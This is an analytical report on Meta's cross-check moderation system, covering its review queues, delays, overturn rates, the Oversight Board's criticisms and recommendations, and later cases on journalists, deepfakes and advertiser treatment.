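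Facebook developed the ranker after interviewing 14 employees from its operations, policy and product teams. They thought the riskiest mistakes were those that could make people believe Facebook was deliberately limiting free expression, especially about politics and social justice or in replies to hateful speech. They also worried about borderline posts, which a reviewer can judge only in context. Facebook interviewed nobody outside the company because, it said, enforcement was complicated to explain. Employees may well know which mistakes cause the company trouble, but they are less likely to hear about a wrongful removal that ruins a small business or cuts off a local campaigner.

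Posts from the ranker's queue went to the same Market Teams that handled ERSR. These teams had to review posts from the listed accounts first and spent whatever time was left on GSR. Their other duties included checking posts that software predicted would go viral. When a Market Team had no capacity, Meta sometimes sent GSR posts to outside contractors.

The first person to review a GSR post usually made the final decision. If a Market Team found that a post broke the rules, the Early Response Team reviewed it only when the team had time left after its ERSR work, and it often had none. Most GSR posts therefore never reached anyone who could apply an escalation-only policy or a newsworthiness allowance. Even counting the guaranteed reviews for listed accounts, cross-check sent only about 0.01% of flagged content to such a reviewer.

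If nobody reviewed a GSR post within two to four days, it left the queue and Meta enforced the original decision. While a post waited, the ranker kept adding newer ones, some with a higher priority, so a post that was not near the front on its first day could easily fall further back.

A time-out of this kind defeats much of the purpose of the extra review. A forbidden post has already been visible during the days when most people see it, and a permitted post still comes down, only later. But the time-out does limit how long a forbidden post can stay up when reviewers are busy. Meta described time-outs as a key way to avoid a backlog in GSR. ERSR had no such limit when the Board examined it, but Meta said in 2023 that it would explore using time-outs there when volumes surged.

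In *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*, Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in December 2022 that content from all 3 billion of Meta's users was now eligible for cross-check. The system had previously worked only from lists. Now the ranker would consider any user's post if Meta flagged it, though there was no guarantee that anyone would review it.

### How long ERSR decisions took

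Meta's internal goal for the Market Team's review ranged from 12 to 120 hours, depending on how serious the potential violation was. In Meta's data from March 2021 to February 2022, ERSR posts waited an average of more than five days for a final decision. The average was about 12 days for posts by users in the United States and about 17 days for Afghanistan and Syria. The longest wait was 222 days.

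The overall average of "more than five days" was probably well above five. Posts from the United States and Canada made up 42% of the content reviewed through ERSR at the time of the Board's briefing. If those posts took 12 days on average, the overall average would be five days even if reviewers had decided every other case instantly. The figures may cover slightly different periods, and Meta gave no separate average for Canada, but neither could explain much of the gap between five days and the average these figures imply.

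These averages do not show how long the most dangerous posts waited. Meta ranked the ERSR queue by severity, with suspected hate speech ahead of suspected spam, and said the longest waits were for low-severity posts. A few very old spam cases can raise an average considerably. Median waits for each severity level would have shown whether dangerous posts were also delayed, but the Board's opinion does not include them.

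### One war photograph on three accounts

In a hypothetical case, three accounts post the same close-up photograph of a shelling victim in a besieged town, with the same caption, at noon on a Monday. A classifier immediately flags all three posts. The injuries are so severe that Meta's rule on graphic content forbids the picture, but Meta could leave it up as newsworthy because it is evidence of an attack on civilians.

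The first account belongs to an international news agency on an ERSR list, so its post stays up. A Market Team reviewer who knows the region sees that the picture breaks the graphic content rule and passes it to the Early Response Team. That team reads the reviewer's notes, decides that the picture is newsworthy and leaves it up, perhaps behind a warning screen. If the team had decided against the post and the case had taken the average time, Meta would have removed it on Saturday or later. Most of the agency's followers who would ever see the picture would have seen it by then.

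A teacher in the town posts the second copy. She is not on any list, but the war is a trending topic, so the ranker gives her post a high priority. Her post also stays up, and for a day or two her treatment looks the same as the agency's. After that, a Market Team reviewer or a contractor who reaches the post will correctly find that it breaks the rule. Neither can apply the newsworthiness allowance, so Meta removes the picture unless the Early Response Team has time to review it. If no reviewer reaches the post, Meta removes it between Wednesday and Friday.

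The teacher's neighbour posts the third copy, and the ranker gives it lower priority because his few followers make it unlikely to spread. Meta removes it on Monday. He may be able to appeal, but an at-scale reviewer who follows the simplified rules will uphold the removal.

The outcome changes if the classifier made a mistake, for example by flagging a picture that shows blood but none of the injuries the rule forbids. The teacher then needs only one competent reviewer, who can be a contractor. GSR is therefore much better at correcting these mistakes than at finding exceptions to a rule, but it can correct them only if someone opens the post in time.

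A similar case occurred in 2023. Meta was removing videos of Hamas kidnapping people on 7 October, even when users shared them to condemn the attack. Relatives of the hostages were sharing such videos to campaign for their release, and Meta decided to allow this with a warning screen. The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* reports that from about 20 October the exception applied only to accounts on the ERSR list, because Meta was unsure whether it had enough reviewers for everyone else. Meta extended the exception to all accounts on 16 November, but only for new posts.

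For almost four weeks, a listed account could post a video that Meta would remove if a hostage's relative posted it from an unlisted account. The Oversight Board thought a gradual introduction was reasonable in principle but found that this one took too long. It also pointed out that Meta had always described cross-check as a way to prevent mistakes, but was now using the list to decide who was covered by a more permissive rule. Meta did need to limit the number of posts its reviewers had to judge. A list of the hostages' families and news organisations would have fitted the reason for the exception better than a list built for many other purposes, though Meta would have had to compile it during a war.

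### What an overturn rate can show

Meta judged cross-check mainly by its overturn rate, the share of reviewed posts that reviewers cleared. For GSR, the rate was about 80% in February 2022 and about 70% between March and May. For ERSR, the rates Meta gave the Board for different periods over about a year ranged from 30% to 90%.

Meta wanted a high overturn rate, reasoning that if reviewers never overturned anything, cross-check would be examining the wrong posts. This is a sensible test of how well the programme selects posts. If the reviewers were right, the GSR figures mean that at least seven in ten of the posts they examined would have been wrongly removed, so the ranker was evidently good at finding doubtful decisions. The ERSR lists were much less dependable. In a period with a 30% overturn rate, Meta's own reviewers judged that seven in ten of the flagged posts did break the rules,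 and most of these had stayed up for days because of who had posted them.

The GSR ranker was designed to pick posts that were likely to be mistakes, so the GSR figures do not mean that 70% or 80% of all Meta's removals were wrong. The figures also do not give the error rate among posts that timed out. The posts that reviewers reached probably had higher priority, so the share of mistakes in the two groups may differ. Still, the Oversight Board thought it highly likely that Meta was wrongly removing a significant number of the posts that timed out, and this seems right.

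An overturn rate counts every second decision that differs from the first as a correction, so it does not show whether the reviewers were right. Meta knew that some of these corrections were mistakes, because its own research attributed some of the views of violating content under cross-check to "incorrect overturns".

The design of ERSR could even raise the overturn rate without making decisions more accurate. Suppose the rules allow 500 of 1,000 flagged posts and forbid the other 500, and each reviewer is again wrong one time in ten. A single reviewer would clear 450 permitted posts and 50 forbidden ones, giving an overturn rate of 50% and 900 correct decisions. A second reviewer who saw only the posts that the first did not clear would clear 45 more permitted posts and 45 more forbidden ones. The overturn rate would rise to 59%, but the number of correct decisions would still be 900, because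 the 45 wrongful removals prevented would be offset by the 45 additional forbidden posts left up.

| | Permitted posts cleared | Forbidden posts cleared | Overturn rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 50% | 900 of 1,000 |
| Two reviewers, either of whom can clear a post | 495 of 500 | 95 of 500 | 59% | 900 of 1,000 |

A company that worries more about wrongful removals may still prefer the second arrangement. To check how accurate its decisions are, it would need people with the full rulebook to review a random sample of both cleared and removed posts again, without knowing the earlier result. The Board received no information showing that Meta measured the accuracy of cross-check decisions. Meta said in 2023 that it would analyse accuracy alongside overturn rates.

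Outside cross-check, Meta uses a system called Dynamic Multi Review to reduce mistakes by repeating reviews. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* describes how it sends a case to more reviewers until a majority agrees, with more reviews for posts that are spreading widely or could do more harm. A majority vote corrects one reviewer's lapse of attention but not a mistake that most reviewers share, as in the wampum belt case.

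## The Oversight Board's 2022 criticism of cross-check and Meta's response

The Oversight Board learned about cross-check in early 2021, while reviewing Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump's accounts. Facebook had not mentioned the programme when it referred the case, but described it when the Board asked whether the company had treated Trump's accounts differently from other people's. In May the Board recommended that Facebook explain how cross-check worked and publish its error rates alongside those of ordinary enforcement. Facebook put a description online but published no error rates. According to Lucas Conceição's *Articulating Legitimacy through Policy Recommendations* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Facebook told the Board that cross-check affected only a small number of decisions.

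That September the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee. In one, a confidential review from 2019, Facebook staff called the company's favouritism towards some users "not publicly defensible" and wrote that "these people can violate our standards without any consequences". The technology newsletter Platformer quotes both passages in *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program*. The Journal reported that cross-check included 5.8 million users in 2020, roughly ten times the number Meta later gave for October 2021. Meta may have cut the lists in between, or the two figures may measure different things.

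The Board publicly demanded an explanation on 21 September, and Facebook briefed it the next day, but the Board concluded that the company had still "not been fully forthcoming". A week after the demand, Clegg announced that Facebook was "proactively asking the board for its input".

The Oversight Board then sent Meta 74 questions. Meta answered 58 fully and 11 partly, left five unanswered, and took months over some of them. Its most important omission was the list of protected accounts. Meta said that disclosing the list would break its legal duties on user privacy, but the Board had legal advice that Meta could have disclosed much more. After almost five months, Meta supplied a version without names. It gave each account's type, the country and language its owner had chosen, and whether Meta considered it "civic" or a "partner". "Civic" covered both serving officials and candidates running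 against them, and "partner" covered both news organisations and celebrities. For a quarter of the listed Instagram accounts, Meta gave no country or language and used neither label. The Board could therefore judge Meta's criteria but could not count how many journalists in a given country had the same protection as the government they reported on.

### Who received the extra protection

The Board agreed that Meta would make mistakes at its scale and needed a way to catch the worst ones. It did not object to second reviews as such, and it accepted that some accounts could have special protection. Its main objection was that Meta gave listed users access to exceptions that almost nobody else could get.

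Meta had repeatedly said that the same policies applied to everyone. The Board called this misleading, because only a tiny share of flagged posts reached anyone who could apply all the policies.

Some people could also get onto the list much more easily than others. Meta had a dedicated team to make sure that all eligible government officials and bodies were on it. One criterion for businesses was how much they spent or earned on Meta's apps. Meta had no comprehensive system for adding journalists and human rights defenders. Employees who knew a region decided case by case, so someone at Meta had to notice a reporter documenting abuses in a small country. The Board feared that the people most at risk of wrongful removal were the least likely to be on the list.

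Posts from the United States and Canada made up 42% of the content reviewed through ERSR, the guaranteed route for listed accounts, although those countries had only 9% of Facebook's monthly users. They had 20% of the listed accounts, so a listed account there generated about three times as many reviews as one elsewhere. The composition of the list therefore explains only part of the gap. North American accounts may post more, or Meta's classifiers may flag more content in English than in languages in which the company has invested less.

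The Board also noted that Meta's average revenue per person in the United States and Canada was about three times that in Europe and 12 times that in Asia-Pacific. A commercial motive would explain the regional gap, but so might a concentration of famous accounts in the United States. Better evidence of the motive comes from Meta, which told the Board that cross-check played an "important role in managing Facebook's relationships" with many business partners. Meta also used spending as a criterion for listing accounts, and ranked them partly by which executives would have to deal with a mistake. The Board concluded that Meta had designed the programme mainly around its business interests while describing it as protection for vulnerable speakers.

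### The Neymar posts

In 2019 the Brazilian footballer Neymar, whose account had more than 100 million followers, posted intimate imagery of another person on Facebook and Instagram without that person's consent. Facebook removed the video more than a day later, after people had viewed it 56 million times, according to the company's internal review. Meta told the Board that a backlog had caused the delay.

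The Board found it hard to understand how such a post could fail to reach the front of the queue if Meta was ranking cases by severity, but Facebook was not yet doing this in 2019. The case is therefore weak evidence of how well the later ranking worked. It does show how much harm a post can do while it waits for review. Even if Facebook had reviewed the video within 12 hours, the shortest target Meta later gave for the first stage of cross-check, the video would probably already have had some 20 million views. Facebook could have prevented most of those views only by hiding the post until it was reviewed.

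Neymar also escaped the usual penalty, which was to disable the account of anyone who posted such material. Meta eventually told the Board that it had only removed the content. Meta later signed a deal with Neymar to stream games exclusively on Facebook, but nothing in the Board's opinion shows that commercial plans influenced the penalty. When the Board asked whether cross-checked users generally received lighter penalties, Meta said it had no statistically significant data and knew of no research on the question, so outsiders can't tell whether Neymar's treatment was exceptional.

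### Too many posts and too little measurement

Meta told the Board that it "never intended to operate with a consistent backlog". It blamed rising volumes and limited staff, and said the posts in the backlog were probably low-severity. The Board replied that Meta itself had decided how many accounts to list and how many reviewers to employ. The shortage of reviewers kept violating posts from listed accounts up for longer and caused more permitted posts from ordinary users to time out before review.

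The Board also criticised how Meta measured success. Meta relied on the overturn rate, which cannot show whether reviewers were right, and on "prevalence", an estimate of the share of all content views that went to violating posts. A company can improve its prevalence figure by removing more borderline posts, because the figure does not count permitted posts removed by mistake. The Board thought that relying on prevalence might encourage Meta to automate removals and neglect context. Meta said it was developing a measure of wrongful removals to publish alongside prevalence. The Board had first asked for error rates in the Trump case and was still waiting for them in December 2022, a year and a half later.

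Meta did not tell users that they were on the cross-check list, nor did it tell people who reported a listed account's post that the report would go through a slower procedure. In May and June 2022, an average of 35% of the content in cross-check could not be appealed to the Board. Since listed accounts have some of the largest audiences on Facebook and Instagram, the Board was probably missing some of the most consequential cases.

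### Meta's defence of the programme

Meta's case for cross-check starts with the harm of removing posts by mistake. It gave the Board three examples of speech that its systems had wrongly removed: hate speech that members of marginalised groups had reshared to condemn it, reporting from conflict zones where banned organisations operate, and health-related nudity such as pictures of breastfeeding. Meta officials added that without guaranteed review, a mistake could cut off information during a natural disaster or political upheaval. Restoring a government's evacuation notice two days after a classifier removed it would be of little use.

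The Board shared the concern but pointed out that Meta had made such mistakes in the breast cancer and wampum belt cases, and had recognised them only after the Board selected those cases. Cross-check had not protected the people Meta cited to justify it. Both removals happened before Meta extended the algorithmic route, GSR, to every user's posts in early 2022, so they are stronger evidence against the old lists than against GSR.

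In its March 2023 reply, Meta also gave a reason for not letting more reviewers apply exceptions. It said that when it had considered giving such decisions to larger groups, "quality and consistency" suffered. This is plausible, because thousands of reviewers would probably apply a rule such as "leave the post up if the public interest outweighs the harm" in many different ways. A rule such as "remove posts showing this kind of injury" leaves less room for disagreement. But Meta gave no figures for how far consistency fell. Consistency is also a poor measure by itself, because reviewers who cannot use an exception will consistently remove posts that qualify for it.

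In a quarterly update, Meta (2023) praised the opinion as the most comprehensive public account of cross-check but disagreed with some of the findings.

### Separating public interest from business

The Board made 32 recommendations. It wanted Meta to list people whose speech matters for human rights or public debate, including journalists, activists, public officials and candidates. Meta could also protect business partners, but in a separate system or at lower priority, so that an advertiser's spam dispute would not delay a journalist's case. The Board also wanted accounts that repeatedly broke the rules to lose the protection.

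Meta agreed to separate the two groups "wherever possible". It argued that the categories overlap, and a newspaper that advertises on Facebook does belong in both. But Meta could use the public-interest route for the newspaper's journalism and the business route for problems with its advertisements. The Board had proposed something similar, with the business route handling advertising, spam rules and limits on account features.

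The Board also wanted reviewers of public-interest posts to be independent of the staff who lobby governments or manage relationships with the users concerned. Meta answered that its Global Operations teams already reported separately from its Public Policy staff, but that it would keep consulting Public Policy for local context. Staff who know a country's politics can help a reviewer understand a post, but the Board wanted them to have no say in the decision because they may also need a favour from the minister who wrote it.

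On two other points, Meta kept the process quicker and less strict than the Board wanted. The Board asked that at least two employees approve each addition to the list. Meta said this would take staff away from urgent cases and offered audits and quality checks instead. Most lists would have annual audits, but Meta was checking a small group of former officials and other civic figures only every three years. Meta also refused to remove accounts from the list for repeated violations alone. Repeated violations would instead bring forward an account's next audit, and the ordinary penalties would still apply.

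### What should happen while a post waits

The Board recommended that Meta hide or remove severe content during the extra review, and reduce the reach of less serious posts. Meta marked this recommendation as "implementing fully", although it mainly promised to continue its existing limited measures and explore others.

The Board also suggested that Meta use overturn rates to decide how to treat posts by default while they await review. If reviewers rarely reversed a certain kind of decision, Meta could enforce the original decision sooner or hide such posts until they were reviewed.

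Suppose 1,000 posts are awaiting review and reviewers will correctly clear 30% of them, the lowest overturn rate Meta reported for listed accounts. Leaving them all up lets people see 700 violating posts, while hiding them all suppresses 300 permitted ones. Leaving them up is better only if hiding a permitted post is more than 2.3 times as harmful as showing a violating one. At a 90% overturn rate, the highest Meta reported, leaving the posts up exposes people to 100 violating posts, while hiding them suppresses 900 permitted ones. Using the same default for both groups makes little sense unless Meta considers hiding a permitted post much worse than showing a violating one.

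Meta agreed to use overturn rates to find cases that needed fewer reviews. But it refused to let past rates influence new decisions, saying this could create a presumption of guilt and treat some regions or languages unfairly. The first reason is weak, because Meta's ranker already uses the estimated probability of a mistake to decide which posts get a second review. The second is stronger, because reviewers who understand a language poorly may miss the classifier's errors and so rarely overturn its decisions. Meta would then remove posts in that language faster because its review was bad. Before relying on a low overturn rate, Meta would need fluent speakers to recheck a sample of decisions.

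Meta also accepted that it should not run cross-check with a backlog. The Board had ruled out shrinking the queue by selecting fewer posts and wanted Meta to hire more reviewers. Meta promised to eliminate the ERSR backlog, possibly using time-outs.

### Whether to mark protected accounts

Meta rejected the proposal to publicly mark the accounts of politicians, state bodies, business partners and media organisations on the cross-check list. It argued that a visible mark would show attackers which accounts to hijack and encourage people to file false reports against them. It also feared that users who knew they had extra protection might post more harmful content. For similar reasons, it refused to let people apply for protection or to warn users who reported a listed account that the review would take longer.

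The Board had anticipated much of this. It proposed stronger security for marked accounts and would have marked human rights defenders only if they opted in. It also observed that many people already assume famous accounts are on the list. An attacker would learn almost nothing new from a mark on a president's page, so Meta's argument is weak for the most prominent accounts. The argument is stronger for a local business or a medium-sized news page, whose protection is not obvious. Meta could have marked only governments and politicians, since secrecy achieves least for them and public scrutiny of their accounts matters most.

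Meta also declined to publish how many views violating posts received while cross-check delayed their removal. That number would be the most direct measure of the programme's harm to other users. Meta said it already published the overall prevalence of harmful content, but cross-checked posts are such a small part of the total that a serious problem among them would hardly change the overall figure. Meta offered a yearly report on cross-check without committing to any particular statistics.

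### What Meta had implemented by June 2026

In March 2023 Meta said it would implement 11 of the 32 recommendations fully and 15 in part. It was still assessing whether one was feasible, and it would take no further action on five. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a status table updated in June 2026, lists 11 as complete, 16 as in progress and the five rejected ones as closed.

| Recommendation | Meta's reply, March 2023 | Meta's status, June 2026 |
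|---|---|---|
| Separate human-rights and business reasons for listing | In part | Assessing feasibility; in progress |
| Keep business considerations out of public-interest reviews | In part | In part; complete |
| Act on severe content while it awaits review | Fully | Fully; complete |
| Run cross-check without a backlog | Fully | Fully; complete |
| Reserve specialist time for posts selected by algorithm | In part | In part; in progress |
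| Use overturn rates to set defaults | In part | In part; in progress |
| Publish regular reports on cross-check | In part | In part; in progress |
| Mark certain listed accounts publicly | No further action | Closed |
| Publish views of violating posts during delays | No further action | Closed |

"Complete" means Meta has done what it agreed to do, which may be less than the Board asked for. For example, the recommendation to keep business considerations out of public-interest reviews is listed as complete, even though Meta had said such considerations would always be part of its operations. Only five of the 32 recommendations are listed as both full and complete. Two of them are in the table, and the other three concern criteria for technical corrections, appeals to the Board, and access to data for outside researchers.

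Meta has also retreated on some commitments. It had agreed in part to separate human-rights and business listings, but more than three years later it was only assessing whether this was feasible. It had also promised to have public-interest posts reviewed by people who can apply exceptions, but downgraded that commitment from "fully" to "in part". Meta did make progress on telling users they were listed and letting them decline, which it went from assessing to implementing in part.

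These labels are Meta's own assessment. The Board had asked for quarterly data on the number of posts waiting for review and the days with a backlog, but the status table lists the backlog work only as complete. That may well be true, but the table doesn't show whether Meta reviewed posts faster or let more of them time out.

### A Somali news page that cross-check missed

A 2025 case tested both routes. A Facebook page with about 90,000 followers carried freelance reporting on Somaliland, which declared independence from Somalia in 1991 but had no international recognition when the case arose. In January 2025 the page published four posts in Somali about politics there, two of which said the authorities had banned coverage of a presidential trip. After two users reported the page, a single reviewer took it down for hateful conduct and removed the four posts, which nobody had reported individually.

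The Oversight Board's *Reporting on Somaliland Current Affairs* (2025) describes how the safeguards then failed. Six reviewers carried out eight reviews of the appeals over the posts, and Meta upheld every removal. One of the six had made the original decisions. Meta's system closed the appeal over the page without human review. Meta later blamed tired reviewers and a fault in a tool that could decide a case automatically when a reviewer stepped away. It restored everything after the Board selected the case, and conceded that neither the page nor the posts had broken its rules.

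The page was not on the list of protected accounts. The algorithm behind GSR could have sent the case to more experienced reviewers but did not, and Meta could not say why. Meta declined to tell the Board how many East African journalists and media organisations were on the list, citing operational constraints and a risk that people would misinterpret the data. However, it was more forthcoming than in 2022, answering 23 of the Board's 26 questions fully and the other three in part.

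One page can't show how often cross-check fails, but the Board found ten more wrongful removals among appeals from Somaliland, which suggests a wider problem with reviews in Somali. The case also matches the weakness the Board had identified in 2022, as Meta still had no dependable way of finding journalists before its systems made a mistake about them.

In *Reporting on Somaliland Current Affairs Bundle* (2025, updated January 2026), Meta promised to list more journalists and activists, particularly where the press is under threat. It said it generally adds them after someone alerts it to past wrongful enforcement or an emerging risk, so a journalist may have to lose a page before qualifying for protection. Meta said it would look for signals that identify such people earlier, and change the GSR algorithm so that specialists may check profiles, pages and groups flagged for severe violations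 before Meta acts on them. It warned that these changes would take time and depended on more basic improvements to its mistake-prevention systems. GSR already depended on spare reviewer time in 2022, and Meta has since begun to replace most of its reviewers with AI.

### How Meta treated large advertisers

Commercial value has also affected enforcement outside cross-check. Jeff Horwitz, who had reported the cross-check story for the Journal, wrote for Reuters in November 2025 about internal Meta documents on fraudulent advertising. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Below that threshold, Meta charged suspected fraudsters more for their advertisements.

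If the software's scores are accurate, 900 of every 1,000 advertisers scored as 90% likely to be fraudulent are fraudsters. With a 95% threshold, Meta lets all 1,000 keep their accounts to avoid banning the 100 honest ones. Meta could instead have sent these cases to human reviewers and suspended the advertisements while they checked. Higher prices may discourage some fraud, but Meta also earns money from the advertisers who pay them.

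The documents also showed that Meta tolerated more violations from large customers than from small ones. A small advertiser might have to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being shut down. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave a selective and distorted picture of its approach. He said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025. Those figures suggest that Meta was acting against fraud, but they don't show whether it treated advertisers equally, because total removals can rise while the largest customers still get more chances.

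### Did the Board repeat the faults it criticised?

In an essay for Verfassungsblog, Conceição accuses the Board of criticising choices it had repeated in its own design. Of the Board's first 30 rulings, 53% concerned Europe or North America and only 13% concerned Central and South Asia. Facebook had about 469 million users in southern Asia, nearly as many as in Europe and North America together. The consultation on cross-check was more lopsided, with 55 of 87 public comments coming from the United States and Canada.

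The comparison with cross-check is only partly fair. North America had 20% of the Board's rulings, less than half the region's share of ERSR reviews. The Board also chooses cases partly for the general questions they raise, and one ruling can change a rule for users everywhere. A regional bias in the Board's work would make it more likely to miss errors in places from which it takes few cases, but it would not make the Board's findings about Meta's bias false.

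The essay does not mention a closer resemblance between the Board and cross-check. Meta restored the breast cancer post, the wampum belt picture and the Somali page only after the Board had selected them. The Board works like another privileged route to careful review for the few users it chooses, while people with equally good appeals are left with the original mistake. The Board can justify this better than Meta could justify its lists, because the Board publishes its reasons and tries to correct the cause as well as the individual case. Whether other users benefit depends on whether Meta carries out the Board's recommendations.

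Meta decides that for itself. Meta also funds the Board, and *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* argues that even the Board's rulings have force only as long as Meta agrees that they do. Chu (2026), in *The Role of Quasi Judicial Oversight*, credits the Board with making Meta more transparent and influencing its policies, but considers it too limited in independence and jurisdiction. The cross-check case supports both points. The Board obtained delay times, overturn rates and regional figures that Meta had not published, but it never saw the names on the list.

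## Backlogs, time limits and reviewer targets

Meta blamed the cross-check backlog on rising volumes and limited staff. The same problem affects its ordinary review queues on a far larger scale. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's own figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023. If each reviewer made 400 decisions a day, they could review about 0.3% of those posts. Most posts need no review, but the number that do can change from hour to hour while the number of reviewers stays much the same.

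### How a queue grows

The simplest model of a queue treats the whole pool of reviewers as one reviewer who completes 1,000 reviews an hour on average. Cases arrive at random, and some take longer than others. The average time from a case's arrival to its decision is then 1 / (hourly capacity − hourly arrivals) hours.

| Arrivals per hour | Spare capacity per hour | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 36 seconds |
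| 990 | 10 | 6 minutes |
| 1,050 | None | Keeps growing, as the backlog rises by 50 cases an hour |

Going from 900 to 990 arrivals adds 10% to the workload but makes the average delay ten times as long. At 1,050 arrivals the formula no longer applies, because the average delay never stabilizes. The backlog reaches 1,200 cases after a day and 8,400 after a week, by which time a new case joining the back of the queue waits more than eight hours.

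Real arrivals are less even than this, because a war or an election produces thousands of similar posts at once. Suppose arrivals jump to 2,000 an hour for two hours, leaving about 2,000 extra cases waiting. A team that normally receives 900 cases an hour can clear 100 of the extra cases each hour and catches up in 20 hours. A team that normally receives 990 needs more than eight days. A manager who looks only at average workload would miss this difference, because both teams can just about keep up on average.

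Ranking cases by severity changes which cases wait but doesn't increase the number of reviews. If 1,050 cases arrive each hour, reviewers following a strict ranking get to 1,000 of them fairly promptly and never open the 50 at the bottom. That is sensible if those 50 are trivial. But the ranking depends partly on classifier scores, so a classifier's mistake can put a post at the bottom and keep it from the reviewer who would have corrected the mistake.

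### The Haitian police station video

Content in a priority queue can still wait a long time for a decision. In a case the Oversight Board ruled on, Meta took nearly three weeks to remove a video that had waited in such a queue. The video showed people entering a police station in Haiti, trying to break into a cell that held an alleged gang member, and threatening violence.

The Board agreed that the video broke Meta's rule on violence and incitement, but a majority overturned the removal because they thought that, after such a long delay, the risk of violence had fallen far enough for Meta to leave the video up as newsworthy. The Board also asked Meta to assess how quickly and effectively it responds to its Trusted Partners, outside organisations that can alert the company to dangerous posts.

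The delay therefore changed which decision was right. Removing the video on the first day might have helped prevent an attack, but removing it three weeks later did little for anyone's safety and took away a record of a public event. A reviewer working through an old backlog has to ask whether enforcement still serves a purpose, which at-scale reviewers have no authority to decide. That question is also harder than whether the post broke a rule on the day it appeared.

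### What a time-out does to unreviewed posts

A time-out keeps a backlog from growing forever by closing some cases without review. In cross-check's General Secondary Review, for instance, Meta enforces its original decision if nobody has reviewed a post within two to four days.

A queue of this kind might receive 5,000 flagged posts a day. If reviewers reach 2,000 of them and find that 70% are allowed, they save 1,400 posts from removal. The other 3,000 time out, and the platform removes them. If the unreviewed posts resemble the reviewed ones, 70% of these, or 2,100, are also allowed, so the platform removes more permitted posts than the reviewers save.

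Reviewed and unreviewed posts may well differ. A ranker that puts likely mistakes first leaves fewer of them among the posts that time out. If the rules allowed only 40% of the unreviewed posts, wrongful removals would fall to 1,200 a day. But rankers also weigh reach and topic, which are weak evidence of whether the classifier was right. If reviewers of Somali are scarce, more Somali posts will time out, and the classifier may be less accurate in Somali to begin with. An error rate of 80% among the unreviewed posts would mean 2,400 wrongful removals a day, so 2,100 isn't a strict maximum.

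The platform could find out by having reviewers check a random 100 of the 3,000 posts each day, which would take 5% of its review capacity. After a week it would know the share of mistakes among all such posts to within three or four percentage points, provided the reviewers were right.

The platform could also reverse the default and leave unreviewed posts up. In the same example, that would keep the 2,100 permitted posts up but also leave 900 forbidden ones visible. In its cross-check opinion, the Oversight Board counts system designs that leave violating content visible after a first review as a form of under-enforcement.

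### Reports that closed without a reviewer

Meta uses a time-out of this second kind for user reports. In the Indian case from the Oversight Board's 2024 decision on explicit AI images, an Instagram account that shared only AI-made or manipulated images of Indian women posted a nude picture resembling a public figure. Her face was visible, the account described its content as AI-generated, and the hashtags confirmed it. Meta's system closed a user's report, and then the same user's appeal, without anyone looking at the picture.

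Meta told the Board that it may automatically close a report if its technology does not detect a high likelihood of a violation and nobody reviews the report within 48 hours. Only reports of child sexual abuse material are exempt.

This rule makes some sense as triage because many reports are mistaken or malicious, and closing the ones that look weakest frees reviewers for the rest. But a user report is useful mainly when the classifier has missed something. If the classifier gives a forbidden post a low score, the report is independent evidence that the score is wrong, but the low score also allows the report to be closed without review. Whenever reviewers are busy, the classifier's score therefore stands by default, even though it conflicts with the policy.

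In the American case in the same decision, a user posted an AI-made image of a famous woman being groped to a Facebook group for AI creations. Meta's specialists had already judged an identical image and put it in a matching bank, so software removed the new copy at once. The uploader appealed, and Meta's system closed that appeal automatically too. The Board agreed with the removal, but an uploader with a valid appeal would have had no review either. Meta had banked the American image partly because of press reports that it was spreading. The Indian image had no such coverage, and Meta banked it only after the Board asked why it had not. Press reports will rarely alert Meta to images of people who aren't famous.

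The Board considered exempting such severe material from automatic closure, and warned that even a 48-hour wait can be harmful. It accepted that Meta needs automation to manage its queues, and said it knew too little about the practice to make a general recommendation.

Legislators have since set their own deadlines for intimate images shared without consent. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a June 2026 decision, lists limits of 48 hours after notification in the United States, 24 hours after a complaint in India, and 48 hours in the United Kingdom. The American law relies on notices from the person depicted or someone acting for them, so a bystander's report like the one in the Indian case probably would not trigger the 48-hour limit. A platform that let a valid notice lapse unread after 48 hours would miss the legal deadline at the same moment.

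### Deepfakes that never reached the front of the queue

The June 2026 decision concerns a video from September 2025, reportedly made with AI, of a woman adjusting her dress with her underwear visible in a few frames. The day after it appeared on Instagram, Meta's system for finding harmful posts that might go viral flagged it, but the post did not get priority for human review. Two users then reported it, and one appealed, but this did not lead to human review either.

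The user who appealed told the Board that the video impersonated a friend who had not consented. Meta's specialists did not examine the post until the Board raised it, and then decided only to restrict it to adults. They said they had no indication that the woman in the video was a real person. Meta also said the post would have broken its rules if she had reported it herself, but she had already closed her account.

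The Board ordered Meta to remove the video. It also proposed letting users name trusted friends or relatives who can report intimate images on their behalf, and adding a separate category for AI-made sexual impersonation to the reporting form. Both changes would give the ranking software information that a report of "pornography" lacks. Meta objects that it can't reliably check whether a third party speaks for the person depicted, and that some people would falsely report images that consenting adults had shared. Having users name their friends or relatives in advance would address much of this objection.

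A report from the person depicted does not always lead to human review, however. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a video in which an apparently AI-generated likeness of a Scottish Labour councillor made an inflammatory statement about refugees and rape. The councillor and another person reported it. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, Meta's systems did not prioritise the post for human review. Both appealed, but no human reviewed the post then either. The album containing the video had more than 5,000 views.

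On 17 September 2026, the Board ordered Meta to remove both this video and a manipulated interview with a young Muslim health campaigner. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, counts nine recommendations across the two cases, to which Meta had 60 days to respond. Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, reported that the Board asked Meta to prioritise AI content when users report it.

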